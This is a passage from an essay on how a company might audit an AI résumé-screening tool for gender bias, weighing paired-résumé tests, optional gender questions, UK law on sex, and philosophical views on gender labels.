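The simplest test is to submit the same résumé twice, once as Andrea and once as Andrew, and compare the scores. The auditor needs to know how people perceive the two names, but not anyone's gender. This test also avoids the problem of small groups. With 2,000 invented résumés that mention they/them pronouns, the margin of error on a 50% rejection rate would be about 2 points instead of 22. The results of such tests can be unexpected. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* cites a 2024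 benchmark in which commercial models that ranked résumés consistently favoured women in several industries.

An auditor can measure unequal treatment without assigning a fixed gender to any applicant, though not without categories of some kind. But paired résumés test only the tool's reaction to whatever the auditor changed. A tool that ignores names might still penalise hedging, or a two-year break to look after a baby. Paired résumés also don't show how real nonbinary applicants fare, since many won't mention their pronouns. To find that out, the company needs to ask applicants about their gender, make the answer optional and keep it where the tool can't use it.

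A British employer may also want to ask about sex. The House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* explains that since April 2025 "sex" in Britain's main discrimination law has meant sex at birth. The law also protects someone treated worse because others believe she is a woman, so even an audit concerned only with the law would have a use for data on perceived gender.

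Defenders of fixed labels could accept all of these tests, though they would probably want one column to stay the same every year so that the company could tell whether its tool was improving. Sullivan would choose sex for that column and object to a list that mixed sex with identity. The paired résumés would suit a follower of Butler best, because they test how a convention works without implying anything about what Andrea really is. The auditor would have to repeat this test, since a name or phrase can lose its association with women, and the result would not apply to a tool in Italy, where Andrea is a man's name.

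Supporters of self-declaration would accept the optional question and the invented résumés. They would object to requiring an answer about sex at birth, or to the company filling in blanks by guessing from names. Keyes would also object to guessing, but leaving the blanks unfilled can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified women who answer the gender question and 30% of those who skip it. If half of them skip it, the true rate for women is 20%, but the audit will show 10%, the same as for men in the earlier example, and miss the gap.

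The company could reduce that risk by comparing rejection rates between names that readers take to be women's and names they take to be men's. This includes applicants who skipped the question, and the label describes the name rather than the applicant. Keyes accepts research on how people perceive names, but might still worry that somebody would later rename the column "gender". It would therefore be safer for the company to delete the labels after counting and store only the totals.
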